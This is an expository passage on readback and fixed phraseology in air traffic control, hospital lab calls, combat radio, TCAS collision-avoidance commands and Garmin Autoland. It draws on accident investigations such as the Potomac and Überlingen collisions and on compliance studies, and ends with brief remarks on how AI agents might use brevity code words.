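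### Why controllers miss wrong readbacks

Knowing the original message makes a readback easier to check, but it also makes an error easier to miss. People tend to hear what they expect to hear (expectation bias), and controllers expect to hear the message they just sent. In the 1993 en route recordings, about one readback in 110 contained an error, so that expectation was correct about 99% of the time.

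The errors controllers missed could be large. One controller told a pilot to descend to "one two thousand", and the pilot read back "two thousand", which was 10,000 feet too low. The controller went on to give the altimeter setting without correcting the error. In another case, the pilot read back both a speed and an altimeter setting incorrectly. The controller corrected the altimeter setting, which came last in the readback, but not the speed. Cardosi notes that controllers are often already thinking about the next clearance while the pilot reads back the last one.

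Controllers overlook some kinds of readback error more often than others. Approach controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings and 5 of 10 wrong speeds, but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of 21 wrong radio frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers assign the same few altitudes and frequencies all day, so a wrong one stands out. Headings vary much more, and a wrong heading usually sounds as plausible as the right one. One controller did not catch a readback in which the pilot had swapped a heading of 310 and a speed of 210.

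Pilots and controllers corrected mismatched call signs even less often. In the 1993, 1994 and 1996 studies, when a pilot and controller used different call signs for the same aircraft, one of them corrected the mismatch in fewer than half the cases. Most of these mismatches were harmless, because controllers can also recognise a pilot's voice and see where the aircraft is. But in one tower recording, flights 218 and 1018 of the same airline were approaching the same runway, and the crew of the aircraft behind accepted a landing clearance meant for the one in front. Either the crew in front landed without acknowledging the clearance, or another transmission blocked their reply.

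Distraction, like expectation, can cause a controller to miss a wrong readback. In 2009, a controller on an unrelated telephone call failed to correct a pilot's wrong readback of a radio frequency. The pilot's light aircraft then collided with a helicopter over the Hudson River, killing nine people. Investigators named the distraction among the probable causes.

### What the recordings cannot show about phraseology

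We can't tell from the tapes whether standard phraseology caused these low error rates, because everyone on them was using some version of it and there is no group without it for comparison.

Analysts found that pilots had used non-standard phraseology in 3 of the 27 en route errors. They found none in the 97 tower cases where a pilot made an error or asked for a repeat. But they did not count how often it occurred in messages that went well. If pilots used it in 11% of all their replies, we would expect about 3 of the 27 errors to include it by chance. Cardosi warns against treating the lack of a relationship as proof that wording doesn't matter.

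Even a full count could misstate the risk of non-standard phrases. Pilots may relax their wording when a message is routine and they are sure of it, which would make these phrases look safer than they are, while controllers may cut words when they are busy, which would make the phrases look more dangerous. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to send crews the same instructions in standard and non-standard wording under the same workload, most likely in a simulator.

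Individual cases do suggest that wording plays some part. One tower controller gave a pilot a heading of 135, then named runway 12, then cleared the aircraft for takeoff. The pilot read back a heading of 120. The controller missed the error and later had to correct the aircraft's course. Cardosi thinks the unusual order may have confused both of them, since the runway and the takeoff clearance normally come first.

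### Laboratory results by telephone

Hospital laboratories telephone urgent results to doctors and nurses, who can mishear a number just as pilots can. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) reports what happened when three health care organisations required whoever took the call to repeat the result. The callers found and corrected 29 errors in 822 calls, or 3.5%. Physicians made 6 errors in 95 calls, the highest rate of any group.

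That is about four times the error rate on approach control, even though it counts only the errors that callers noticed. The study therefore gives no value for h, and it does not show how many of the errors would have harmed a patient. The readbacks took little time, adding an average of 12.8 seconds to each call, or about six minutes of calling time for each error corrected.

Radio frequencies have much less spare time. In the approach control recordings that Prinzo and colleagues studied, each aircraft used about 76 seconds of airtime, and a new one called every 66 to 86 seconds on average. A controller who insisted on a full readback of every message would need extra airtime when little was available.

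### Do 70 to 80% of incidents involve miscommunication?

Writers on aviation safety often say that 70 to 80% of incidents, or even of accidents, involve miscommunication, which seems hard to reconcile with an error rate below 1%. Wilson, who gives the figure as more than 70%, cites a 1981 NASA report by Billings and Cheaney. The researchers evaluated 28,000 reports that pilots and controllers sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System in its first five years, and more than 70% involved a problem with "information transfer", mainly by voice.

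Besides mishearing, information transfer problems include messages that were incomplete, inaccurate, ambiguous, late or never sent, and recipients who weren't listening. Readback can catch some of these problems, but not a controller's failure to give a warning. The 73% figure in the previous section also refers to information transfer problems in general.

As with that figure, the reports describe occasions when something went wrong, and people send them in voluntarily, as *Pilot and Controller Communications* (1994) points out. The NASA figure is a share of reported incidents, not of accidents or messages. It is compatible with an error rate below 1%, because even a low rate produces thousands of errors in millions of messages.

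### The Washington collision

On the night of 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter and a regional jet flying for American Airlines collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), reconstructs the radio traffic almost second by second.

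Just under two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was just south of a bridge, at 1,200 feet, "circling runway three three". The crew didn't hear the word "circling" because of interference. It might have alerted them that the jet would leave the line of aircraft heading for runway 1 and turn across the helicopter's route. The instructor pilot, who was handling the radio, replied almost immediately that he had the traffic in sight and asked for visual separation, in which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for staying clear of it. The controller approved the request.

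Twenty seconds before the collision, with a conflict alert sounding in the tower, the controller asked whether the crew had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it. During that instruction one of the helicopter pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". ("Two five" was the end of the helicopter's call sign, PAT25.) The instructor pilot again reported an aircraft in sight and asked for visual separation, and the controller again approved it. The two aircraft were then less than a nautical mile apart.

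Neither of the instructor pilot's replies was a readback. "Traffic in sight" confirmed only that he had received a message about traffic and could see an aircraft. It did not confirm which aircraft he saw, where it was or where he expected it to go. Five airliners were approaching from the south at the time of the first call, and from the helicopter they looked like a tight cluster of lights. The NTSB concluded that he had not positively identified the jet and had probably picked out the wrong aircraft. He would have given the same reply if he had picked out the right one, so the controller could not tell from the reply whether he had.

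The replies also did not reveal that words had been lost. The instructor pilot repeated neither "circling" nor "pass behind", and he could not have known that either was missing. In the model, r was zero for both errors, and the controller could not have detected them however carefully he listened to the replies.

Routine had made the phrase less informative than the rules intended. Pilots were supposed to identify an aircraft before asking for visual separation, but one Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes replied before he had seen the traffic, if he knew it was too far away to be an immediate threat. The NTSB thought the accident pilot had probably formed the same habit. Controllers relied on visual separation to keep traffic moving, and took the reply to mean that the crew knew where the other aircraft was.

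Expectation bias made the misunderstanding harder to notice. In the previous year, only 5 to 7% of aircraft arriving from the south had landed on runway 33. Six seconds before the collision, the instructor pilot told the pilot flying to move left, adding "I think that's why he's asking". Moving left would have taken them further from aircraft landing on runway 1, but the jet was coming from the left.

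A required readback of the last instruction might have revealed that the crew had not heard "pass behind". But the instructor pilot's reply began only 15 seconds before the collision, and the controller would have needed several of those seconds to repeat the instruction. A standard safety alert, with the other aircraft's position and an instruction such as a turn or a climb, might have done more. The NTSB concluded that either crew could have acted to avoid the collision if the controller had issued one. Instead, he asked a question that did not tell the helicopter crew where to look. Even a perfect readback of that question would not have corrected his decision to ask it instead of issuing an alert.

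The two crews also did not hear each other's replies, because helicopters and airliners used separate frequencies. Both could hear the controller, but the helicopter crew could not hear the jet's crew accept the approach to runway 33 and read back their landing clearance. On a shared frequency, a readback also tells everyone else what an aircraft is about to do, but more people on one frequency block each other more often.

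Radio problems were not the main cause of the accident. The NTSB's statement of probable cause lists a helicopter route close to the runway approach, the FAA's failure to act on earlier warnings, too much reliance on visual separation and an overloaded tower, among other factors. It does not mention the blocked words.

Blocked transmissions are still a common weakness of the loop. Lennertz and colleagues found that almost 2% of transmissions in the Kansas City recordings, about 70, were partly or wholly blocked, compared with nine wrong readbacks. If the pilot hears nothing and stays silent, the controller will usually try again. It is more dangerous when the pilot hears part of the message and gives a reply that fits, as happened in Washington. Controllers have no system to alert them when two people transmit at once, and the NTSB has recommended that the FAA introduce one.

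## Code words, fixed formats and readback in combat radio

The helicopter crew over the Potomac missed the words "pass behind" because somebody pressed a switch at the wrong moment. Soldiers use much the same methods as pilots and controllers, but on a combat radio net an enemy can deliberately jam the channel, listen to it or impersonate a friend on it. Allies may also have learned a different list of words.

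### How the services agree on a code word

ALSSA's April 2025 brevity manual lists codes for air, land, sea and space operations, for use by voice and in text chat. It leaves out codes that only one service uses. Many entries have a label, such as air-to-air or surface-to-surface, that shows which kind of operation the definition applies to. ALSSA warns that the codes provide no security. The manual is public, so an eavesdropper can look up any word in it.

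ALSSA began revising the 2025 edition in January 2024, held a joint working group in April and started a worldwide review in May. The participants included doctrine and training commands, as well as weapons squadrons and air control squadrons, whose members use the words on the radio. ALSSA published the edition in April 2025 and scheduled a working group on the next one for May 2026.

The revision added 22 terms, removed one, and changed or clarified 26. The changed terms are probably the most dangerous, because a listener who knows the old meaning has no reason to ask about it, as they might with an unfamiliar word. In ALSSA's 2020 edition, "bruiser" meant any friendly anti-ship missile launched from the air. It now means only a short-range, subsonic one, and "kraken" covers those with a longer range. Someone who missed the change would hear "bruiser" correctly but misunderstand which missiles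 it covers.

ALSSA forwards terms to NATO, which can adopt or alter them for its own list, *Joint Brevity Words*, but the two lists still differ a good deal. The American manual marks a word with one asterisk if NATO gives it a different meaning and with two if NATO does not have it. More than a hundred entries have two. In American use, "weapons" followed by "free", "tight" or "hold" tells air defence crews what they may fire at, while in NATO use "weapons" concerns the munitions a unit has left. An allied crew could therefore mistake an American order about when to fire for a request to report its remaining missiles.

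### Words that are easy to confuse

"Tally" means that a pilot has seen a target, a non-friendly aircraft or an enemy position, while "visual" means that the pilot has seen a friendly aircraft, ship or ground position. In ordinary English both would be "I see it", and a pilot who swaps the code words reports friends as enemies. A pilot who can't see an enemy says "no joy", and one who can't see a friend says "blind".

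This pair carries more information than the "traffic in sight" of the Washington collision, because it tells the listener what kind of thing the speaker believes they see. It doesn't identify the specific object, so a pilot who has found the wrong vehicle will still say "tally."

On an air defence net, "cease fire" and "hold fire" are different orders, though they mean nearly the same thing in everyday speech. "Cease fire" means to stop shooting but let missiles already in flight continue to their targets. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop shooting and also destroy the missiles in flight. If an air defence crew has just fired at a friendly aircraft by mistake, saying "cease fire" instead of "hold fire" could kill the aircraft's crew. Both orders also end in "fire", so a listener who hears only that word can't tell which was given.

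ALSSA has fixed at least one weakness of this kind. In the 2020 edition, "rolex" moved a mission's timetable, and "plus" or "minus" showed whether it moved later or earlier, so static over that one short word could have turned a delay into an early start. ALSSA now uses "rolex" only for delays and has added "leeroy" for moving the timetable earlier. This works only if people know both words, and "leeroy" is one of the words missing from NATO's list.

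Other entries depend heavily on context. "Hot" has five numbered definitions, including an area likely to come under fire and a patrolling aircraft's turn towards the expected threat. Civil aviation follows the rule of one meaning per phrase imperfectly, and combat radio follows it even less strictly. Text chat can also be ambiguous, even though it has no radio noise. For example, "decon" stands for either "deconflict" or "decontaminate".

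### Requests for artillery

Code words shorten the parts of a message, and fixed formats set which parts it must have. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a handout for new officers, teaches observers to request artillery with six elements in three transmissions. The first identifies the caller and the type of mission, the second gives the target's location, and the third describes the target and specifies how to engage it and when to fire. The fire direction centre, which works out the settings for the guns, reads back each transmission in turn. If the observer sends "Grid 347 689, over", the centre answers "Grid 347 689, out".

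Splitting the request into separate transmissions should reduce readback errors, as it did in Morrow and Rodvold's flight simulation. It also confines an error to one transmission.

Even the first, very short transmission needs a readback, because losing one word can change its meaning. Observers can give a location as a map grid reference or as a direction and distance from themselves, a method called "polar". They announce "polar" but not "grid", because grid is the default. If static removes "polar", the message becomes a valid grid request. The centre's readback would also lack the word, so the observer could notice the error. The next transmission offers a second chance to catch it, since it opens with either "grid" or "direction".

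An observer who makes a mistake says "correction" and sends the entire transmission again. Civil pilots only go back to the last correct phrase. The military procedure takes slightly longer but leaves no doubt about which earlier figures still apply.

The call is a request, and the centre decides how to attack the target. It tells the observer which unit will fire, how many rounds it will fire and any changes to the request, and the observer reads this back. Each side therefore reads back the other's message, so each can check the other's understanding of what is about to happen.

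A soldier who misses part of a message on a combat radio net should ask for it again with "say again" rather than "repeat". In artillery, "repeat" is an order to fire again with the same method and volume of fire.

### Requests for air support

Controllers on the ground use a nine-line brief to direct aircraft against targets close to their own troops. It gives a starting point, the heading and distance from there to the target, the target's elevation, description and location, how the controller will mark it, where friendly troops are, and which way the aircraft should leave. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Close Air Support (CAS)* (2003) required readback of the elevation (Line 4), the location (Line 6) and any restrictions, by voice or data link. As in civil aviation, the strictest acknowledgement applies to the items where an error could do the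 most harm.

Allies have used other versions of the brief. *Close Air Support*, an older Marine Corps manual, reproduces a NATO brief with lettered items instead of numbered lines. Items A to J are compulsory, K to O are optional, and the receiver must read back A, D and H. A controller who asked for "Line 6" would be using a label that version didn't have.

Doctrine can add a visual check when spoken communication is less reliable. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Aviation Employment Considerations* gives language barriers with coalition aircraft as one reason to choose the strictest of three types of control. Before clearing the aircraft to attack under this type, the controller must see both it and the target, and judge from the aircraft's path where the weapon will land.

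A later edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-09.3*, also added procedures for several targets on Line 6, explained when controllers may abbreviate the first three lines, and introduced a "game plan", a short summary of the coming attack that precedes the nine lines.

Brady (2021) complained in *Less Is More* that some controllers then put too much into the summary. Brady, who commanded a squadron of A-10 attack aircraft, had received a game plan that fixed the weapons, the order of the two aircraft, the interval between them and the direction of each attack. His preferred version only named the type of control and the method of attack and mentioned two target locations. He points out that since 1995, doctrine has described the nine-line brief as a way for crews to judge whether they have the information they need, and has said that it does not dictate their tactics.

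Brady argues from experience, without measurements, but he identifies a real problem. A format that always puts the target's elevation in the same place helps the crew check it. If the sender also includes many decisions that the crew is better placed to make, the crew must either follow a poor plan or spend time renegotiating it over the radio.

### A wrong position, correctly received

On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a satellite-guided bomb on US special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar, killing three American soldiers and several Afghans. *The Washington Post* reported in March 2002 that US officials had traced the error to a battery change. The air controller had worked out the target's coordinates on a handheld GPS receiver when its battery died. After he replaced it, the receiver came back on showing its own position, and he passed those coordinates to the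 bomber without realising.

Nothing in that account suggests that the crew misheard him. The bomb went to the position he had sent, so this was a decision error. The readback requirement the Joint Chiefs introduced in 2003 would not have saved anyone, because the controller would have confirmed the coordinates.

Other fields in the brief could sometimes expose an error like this. If the controller took the target's elevation from a map, a crew that compared it with the height of the ground at the given coordinates might find a mismatch. But if the elevation came from the same faulty source as the coordinates, the two would agree. The line for friendly troops has a similar weakness when the controller gives their position as a direction and distance from the target. A wrong target then shifts the friendly troops on the crew's map by the same amount, and the brief still looks consistent. To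 catch the error, the crew needs to know the friendly troops' position from another source.

### How good the evidence is

Doctrine sets rules, but it doesn't show how often soldiers mishear a grid reference or how many of those errors a readback catches. The 2025 brevity manual lists only two references, the Defense Department's dictionary and NATO's list of brevity words, and neither is a listening test. ALSSA relies on review by experienced users, who will know which words have caused trouble. But when Moser's group tested the spelling alphabet in noise, they found confusions that nobody had suspected, and reviewers reading a draft on paper would probably miss those.

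Open data is also scarcer than in civil aviation. The FAA was able to have analysts count errors on hours of tape from ordinary working days, but armed forces have good reasons not to release recordings of combat traffic. An accident investigation covers a single failure, in which the effects of wording, equipment, fatigue and judgement are hard to separate. The case for combat phraseology and readback therefore rests mostly on experience, individual accidents and results from quieter settings, none of which isolates the effect of the wording or the readback.

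Military medicine has the same problem. *Miscommunication and Risk in the Military Prehospital Environment* (Elzey, Lauria and Rush, *Journal of Special Operations Medicine*, 2025) describes four cases and notes that the medical literature had not yet studied miscommunication in this setting. It concludes that readbacks "may have" reduced or prevented actual or potential harm in each case. Some of the cases support that conclusion much more strongly than others.

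The clearest case took place in a helicopter carrying a badly injured child. One rescuer drew up 50 milligrams of ketamine, an anaesthetic, and shouted to a colleague to give 10. The colleague thought he was meant to give the whole syringe, and did. The child suffered no ill effects. Both men said afterwards that they couldn't hear each other, and neither had used a readback. If the colleague had read back "giving fifty", he would have exposed the mistake before the injection.

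In another case, a medic arrived at a field hospital after a bombing that caused 125 casualties. The physician in charge, who was not a native English speaker, told him that an unconscious patient was "expectant". In triage, that means the patient is expected to die and will wait while others are treated. The medic had doubts but deferred. When he came back and asked again, the physician answered, "We are expecting him." After a slower conversation, they agreed that the man needed immediate care, and two weeks later he was reportedly doing well. A word-for-word readback would not have caught the misunderstanding, because the medic would have said "expectant" and the physician would have agreed. The medic needed to rephrase the message, for instance by asking whether the physician thought the man would die.

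In the remaining two cases, the main problem was that people didn't pass on information. In one, a hospital team took over a casualty without a formal handover, nobody loosened the tourniquet on his leg in time, and he lost the leg. In the other, a junior rescuer followed a patient into a hospital when his senior colleague expected him back at the helicopter, which left without him. Readback can't help when nobody sends the message. A handover format would probably have helped the first casualty more than readback, because a receiver who sees an empty field can ask about it. ATMIST, a format that rescue teams already use, ends with a field for treatments given, which would include the tourniquet.

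Elzey and colleagues also review other people's research on standard wording. They report that teams generally work more efficiently with standard terms, and that people seem to coordinate better when they hear phrases they expect. They were surprised to find that, under heavy mental workload, teams that communicated less performed better. This is a correlation, and skilled teams may simply need fewer words, but it suggests that requiring a readback of everything could do harm. Elzey and colleagues nonetheless recommend that medics confirm instructions aloud in all real-time treatment and handovers. They also call for readbacks for drugs and other high-consequence treatment, and short standard calls for well-rehearsed actions.

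The model exchange between medics has a third step that civil radio usually lacks. One medic states the dose, the second repeats it as he says what he is about to inject, and after the injection he reports what he injected. This final report can reveal that he read the instruction back correctly but then did the wrong thing, although for a drug it comes too late to prevent the mistake.

### When an enemy shares the channel

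Soldiers can't assume, as air traffic controllers normally can, that whoever answers is who they claim to be. In the brevity manual, "Gingerbread" is a warning that someone on the net may be imitating a friendly voice. "Authenticate" is a request for the answer to a coded challenge, or the reply that gives it. "Chattermark" is an instruction for everyone to begin the procedures they agreed in advance for a jammed radio.

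A correct readback shows that somebody received the message, but an impostor can also read it back perfectly, so a secret challenge is needed to confirm who received it. Readback also keeps both parties on the air longer, which gives an enemy more to overhear, so some calls don't require it. After "push" and a frequency, for example, listeners change channel and need not acknowledge. This saves a transmission from every aircraft, but the sender doesn't learn who missed the call until somebody fails to appear on the new frequency.

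### AI agents and uncrewed aircraft on the net

The 2025 manual has two entries specifically for uncrewed aircraft. "Side kick" is a call to start teaming between crewed and uncrewed aircraft that have not yet set up a link, with a number from 1 to 4 for how closely they will work together. "LL", new in this edition, is a chat abbreviation for a lost link with an uncrewed aircraft. Neither entry is meant for conversation, so an aircraft that took spoken orders would have to use the general words, such as "roger", "wilco" and "unable", and use them strictly. An agent that says "roger" as a polite reply to an order it is not going to carry out would be following the manual, but could still mislead a busy pilot.

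If such an agent used everyday English, it might say "please repeat that" after missing a grid reference, but on an artillery net "repeat" is a request to fire again. Engineers can easily ban that word. Permitted words with two meanings are harder to deal with, and a serious example in the manual is "hostile". On the radio, it means an enemy that the rules of engagement authorise crews to fire on, while "bandit" means an identified enemy without that authority. But "hostile" is also an identity label on tactical data links, and ALSSA warns against confusing the two. An agent that read the data-link label aloud would turn an identification into permission to shoot. Readback would not catch the error, because the word is on the approved list and the pilot would repeat it correctly.

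The list of code words is revised often. Engineers can load a new edition into an agent in an afternoon, but crews take months to learn it and allies may never adopt it. The agent should therefore use the edition its listeners know, even if it is not the newest. A language model may also have learned several editions from its training text, along with looser uses of the same words in films and games. Restricting it to the words on the current list would not by itself ensure that it used "bruiser" with its current meaning.

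The Kandahar bombing suggests a check that an agent could perform better than a hurried person. Before passing on a target's coordinates, the agent could compare them with its own position and the last reported positions of friendly troops, and query any match. This check would test the meaning of the message, and it would need position reports from a device other than the one that supplied the target.

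## Warning systems that already speak in fixed phrases

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) already gives airline crews urgent orders from a closed vocabulary. When another aircraft gets dangerously close, a voice in the cockpit tells the crew to climb, descend or level off. TCAS works independently of air traffic control, as a last resort when controllers have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It came into use in 1990, and at least 25,000 aircraft now have TCAS II, the version that issues commands as well as warnings.

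### From detection to command

TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, and their transponders automatically reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to work out how far away each aircraft is and how fast the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the time until the two aircraft are closest. John Morrel, a scientist at the Bendix Aviation Corporation, proposed this calculation in 1956, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from Europe's air navigation safety organisation. Warnings at a fixed distance would leave much less time to avoid a fast aircraft than a slow one. Two aircraft closing at 960 knots are nearly 11 nautical miles apart forty seconds before their closest point, while two closing at 240 knots are less than 3.

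TCAS first announces "traffic, traffic" 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, according to the *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022). This warning prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a command. If the danger persists, TCAS issues the command, officially called a "resolution advisory" (RA). RAs direct only vertical movement, because TCAS doesn't measure sideways positions accurately enough to order a turn. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units exchange data and choose compatible manoeuvres, so one crew hears "climb, climb" and the other "descend, descend". "Clear of conflict" means the danger has passed.

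ICAO's standard model of a pilot allows five seconds to begin the manoeuvre. Changing from level flight to a climb of 1,500 feet per minute takes another 3.1 seconds, and after that the aircraft gains 25 feet every second. If the command came 25 seconds before the closest point, the aircraft would be about 460 feet above its original level at that point. Each second of further delay would reduce that height by 25 feet.

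### Why pilots don't read the command back

TCAS cannot receive a spoken reply, and a pilot who spent two seconds repeating the command before moving the controls would lose 50 feet of vertical separation.

TCAS can also check what the aircraft does, which is more useful than checking the pilot's words. Pilots sometimes read an instruction back correctly and then do the wrong thing, as the level busts in the first section showed. EUROCONTROL's *Version 7.1 is coming* (2012) describes how the current version of TCAS II, 7.1, monitors whether each aircraft is responding correctly. If one crew isn't following its command, TCAS can reverse the command to the crew that is, for example with "climb, climb NOW". Pilots should respond to a reversal within 2.5 seconds.

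This check is slower than a hearback. TCAS waits at least ten seconds before reversing a command, because the crew needs time to respond, and it won't reverse one in the last four seconds before the aircraft are closest. A readback might reveal a misunderstanding sooner, but the machine would have to recognise speech reliably in a cockpit full of alarms. Checking the action may be the better choice when time is short and the agent can measure whether the operator has acted. A readback is more necessary when the agent can't measure this, such as when it advises a nurse on an injection.

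### From "adjust vertical speed" to "level off"

Before version 7.1, the most common command was "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which accounted for nearly two-thirds of all RAs in European airspace (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). It required a climbing or descending crew to reduce its vertical speed to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet per minute. The phrase gave neither the required speed nor a direction, so pilots had to find both on their instruments.

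Some pilots increased their vertical speed when they should have reduced it. EUROCONTROL found as many as 23 incorrect responses a year, and another study identified 15 opposite responses in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near-collision in which the pilot of an Airbus A319, climbing to 26,000 feet, responded to the command by climbing much faster. The command was the only one in TCAS whose words did not make the required manoeuvre clear.

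Pilots could also cause trouble while obeying the command. A crew told to slow its climb to 500 feet per minute might continue at that rate through its assigned level, which could trigger another alert in an aircraft above.

Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". Europe required the new version on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones by December 2015. "Level off" always means a vertical speed of zero, so pilots don't need a number, and they already perform the manoeuvre on every flight. Levelling off is sometimes a stronger response than the situation requires, but the designers accepted this to get a command that crews could understand immediately. Because they changed the required action as well as the words, any later improvement can't be credited to the wording alone.

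In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to study how pilots now respond to TCAS commands. They assessed responses to 1,029 climb, descend and level-off commands, each the first in its encounter, by two methods. Method A compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the speed TCAS had ordered. Method B tested whether the speed had changed enough in the right direction, allowing for the standard five-second reaction and a normal rate of acceleration.

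| Command | Cases | Followed (A) | Opposite (A) | Followed (B) | Opposite (B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 22% | 18% | 30% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 25% | 6% | 34% | 4% |
| Level off | 759 | 43% | 42% | 63% | 0.1% |
| All | 1,029 | 38% | 34% | 55% | 1% |

Method A classified 315 crews as responding to "level off" in the opposite direction, while Method B classified only one that way. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, a typical rate when this command is issued. After five seconds of reaction time and three seconds of normal acceleration, it is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute. Method A can count that as an opposite response, although the pilot has done exactly what the standard model requires.

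Method B is therefore the better guide to whether pilots misunderstood the command. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that Method A over-counts opposite responses, though they want to confirm this with recordings from the aircraft. The international federations of pilots (IFALPA) and controllers (IFATCA) repeated the 34% figure in *TCAS Needs Your Help!* as a warning to their members. Taken alone, that figure makes wrong-way flying look far more common than it probably is.

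One wrong-way response in 759 suggests that the new command works. This rate can't be compared directly with the older figures, which are numbers of known cases, not a share of all commands. The study also assumed that every aircraft had version 7.1.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 bound for Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft bound for Brussels were flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany on crossing courses. Both had TCAS II. They collided near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard.

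Fifty seconds before the collision, both crews heard "traffic, traffic". Seven seconds later the controller, who had noticed the conflict late, told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet, and they began descending. With 36 seconds left, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. One Tupolev pilot said the system was telling them to climb, and another answered, "He is guiding us down." The controller repeated his instruction. The Tupolev crew kept descending, while the 757 crew followed TCAS and descended too.

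Each instruction to the Tupolev was sensible on its own. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, so if the 757 had stayed at 36,000, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The German investigators concluded that there would have been no collision if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The collision happened because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the 757's crew followed TCAS.

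The Tupolev crew had heard both orders correctly, so clearer words would not have helped. A readback would only have confirmed the controller's instruction to descend. He needed to know about the conflicting TCAS command, but he did not know that TCAS had issued any commands. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev crew never told him about theirs.

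The manuals had not settled whether TCAS or the controller should take priority. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably read as putting the controller first. TCAS version 7.0, which both aircraft carried, could also fail to reverse its commands when two converging aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in altitude. A reversal might have sent the 757 up while the Tupolev was still going down.

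A similar conflict had arisen over Japan 17 months earlier. A Boeing 747 crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, while a DC-10 crew followed their TCAS command to descend. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented a collision but injured 100 people aboard the 747. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), published in the month of the Überlingen accident, describes another encounter in which a controller's instruction contradicted TCAS.

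ICAO amended its rules in November 2003 to give a TCAS command precedence over a controller's instruction, MiGFlug reports. IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM* describes the procedure, in which the pilot follows the command and immediately notifies the controller if doing so means departing from the current clearance. ICAO (2022) stressed in a letter that once a pilot reports such a manoeuvre, the controller must not try to modify it. There are some exceptions to following the command, such as when doing so would fly the aircraft into the ground.

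The rule favours TCAS because the two TCAS units coordinate their commands, but neither takes account of what a controller has just told one of the crews. A controller's sensible instruction to one aircraft can therefore undo a plan that depends on both. An AI agent in the cockpit would add another source of orders. Even if it used perfect phraseology, regulators would have to decide in advance whether crews should obey it over the controller, and how crews and controllers would learn that the orders conflicted.

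### How often pilots obey

Clear wording does not ensure that pilots comply. The direction in "climb, climb" is clear, yet Method B found that only 30% of crews followed it properly within eight seconds. Another 41% moved in the right direction but too weakly, and 24% made no measurable change. The results for "descend" were similar. Crews did worse when they had to leave level flight. After eight seconds, 15 of the 22 level aircraft ordered to climb had not responded, nor had 9 of the 16 ordered to descend.

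Across all the commands in the table, 55% of crews complied under Method B and 31% responded too weakly. Airline crews complied more often than business aircraft crews (59% against 40%). Fortune (2015) reported that an earlier EUROCONTROL study found about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms. The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable because they depend heavily on how strictly analysts judge a slow or weak response.

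Non-compliance can leave aircraft much closer together. In the closest encounters that Michalski and Drozdowski examined, the two aircraft whose crews followed a climb command passed an average of 625 feet above or below the other aircraft, while the 17 whose crews did not respond averaged 297 feet. These are very few cases, and some crews may not have responded because they could see the other aircraft and judged it no threat.

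The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Many pilots are thought to delay levelling off until they reach the level the controller assigned. If so, these crews are still putting the controller's clearance ahead of the machine's instruction, though with much less danger than at Überlingen.

Unfamiliarity is another possible reason. The recordings contained 1,256 first commands in more than nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would hear one roughly every nine years, so nearly all practice has to come from training. The *TCAS RA Survey* found that pilots practised the rarer commands, in which the aircraft must pass through the other's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

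Airbus describes another way to improve compliance, a function that helps crews follow TCAS commands through the autopilot and the guidance on their displays. When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre, the crew's understanding of the spoken phrase matters less, because the phrase mainly serves to explain why the aircraft is moving.

Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about five, even with imperfect compliance. But crews get this protection only when TCAS is working and set to give commands. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that TCAS was set to give warnings without commands on 0.6% of flights and was not working at all on another 1.4%. Crews in the warnings-only setting can still see other traffic on their display, so they may not notice that no command will come. Users of a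 warning system need some way to tell whether its silence means that there is no danger or that the system has failed.

### An aircraft that announced its own emergency

Autoland, an emergency system from the American avionics company Garmin, sends fixed messages from the aircraft to controllers. If the pilot can't fly, it chooses an airport, announces the landing plan by radio and lands the aircraft. By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but there was only one recorded use in a real emergency, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026).

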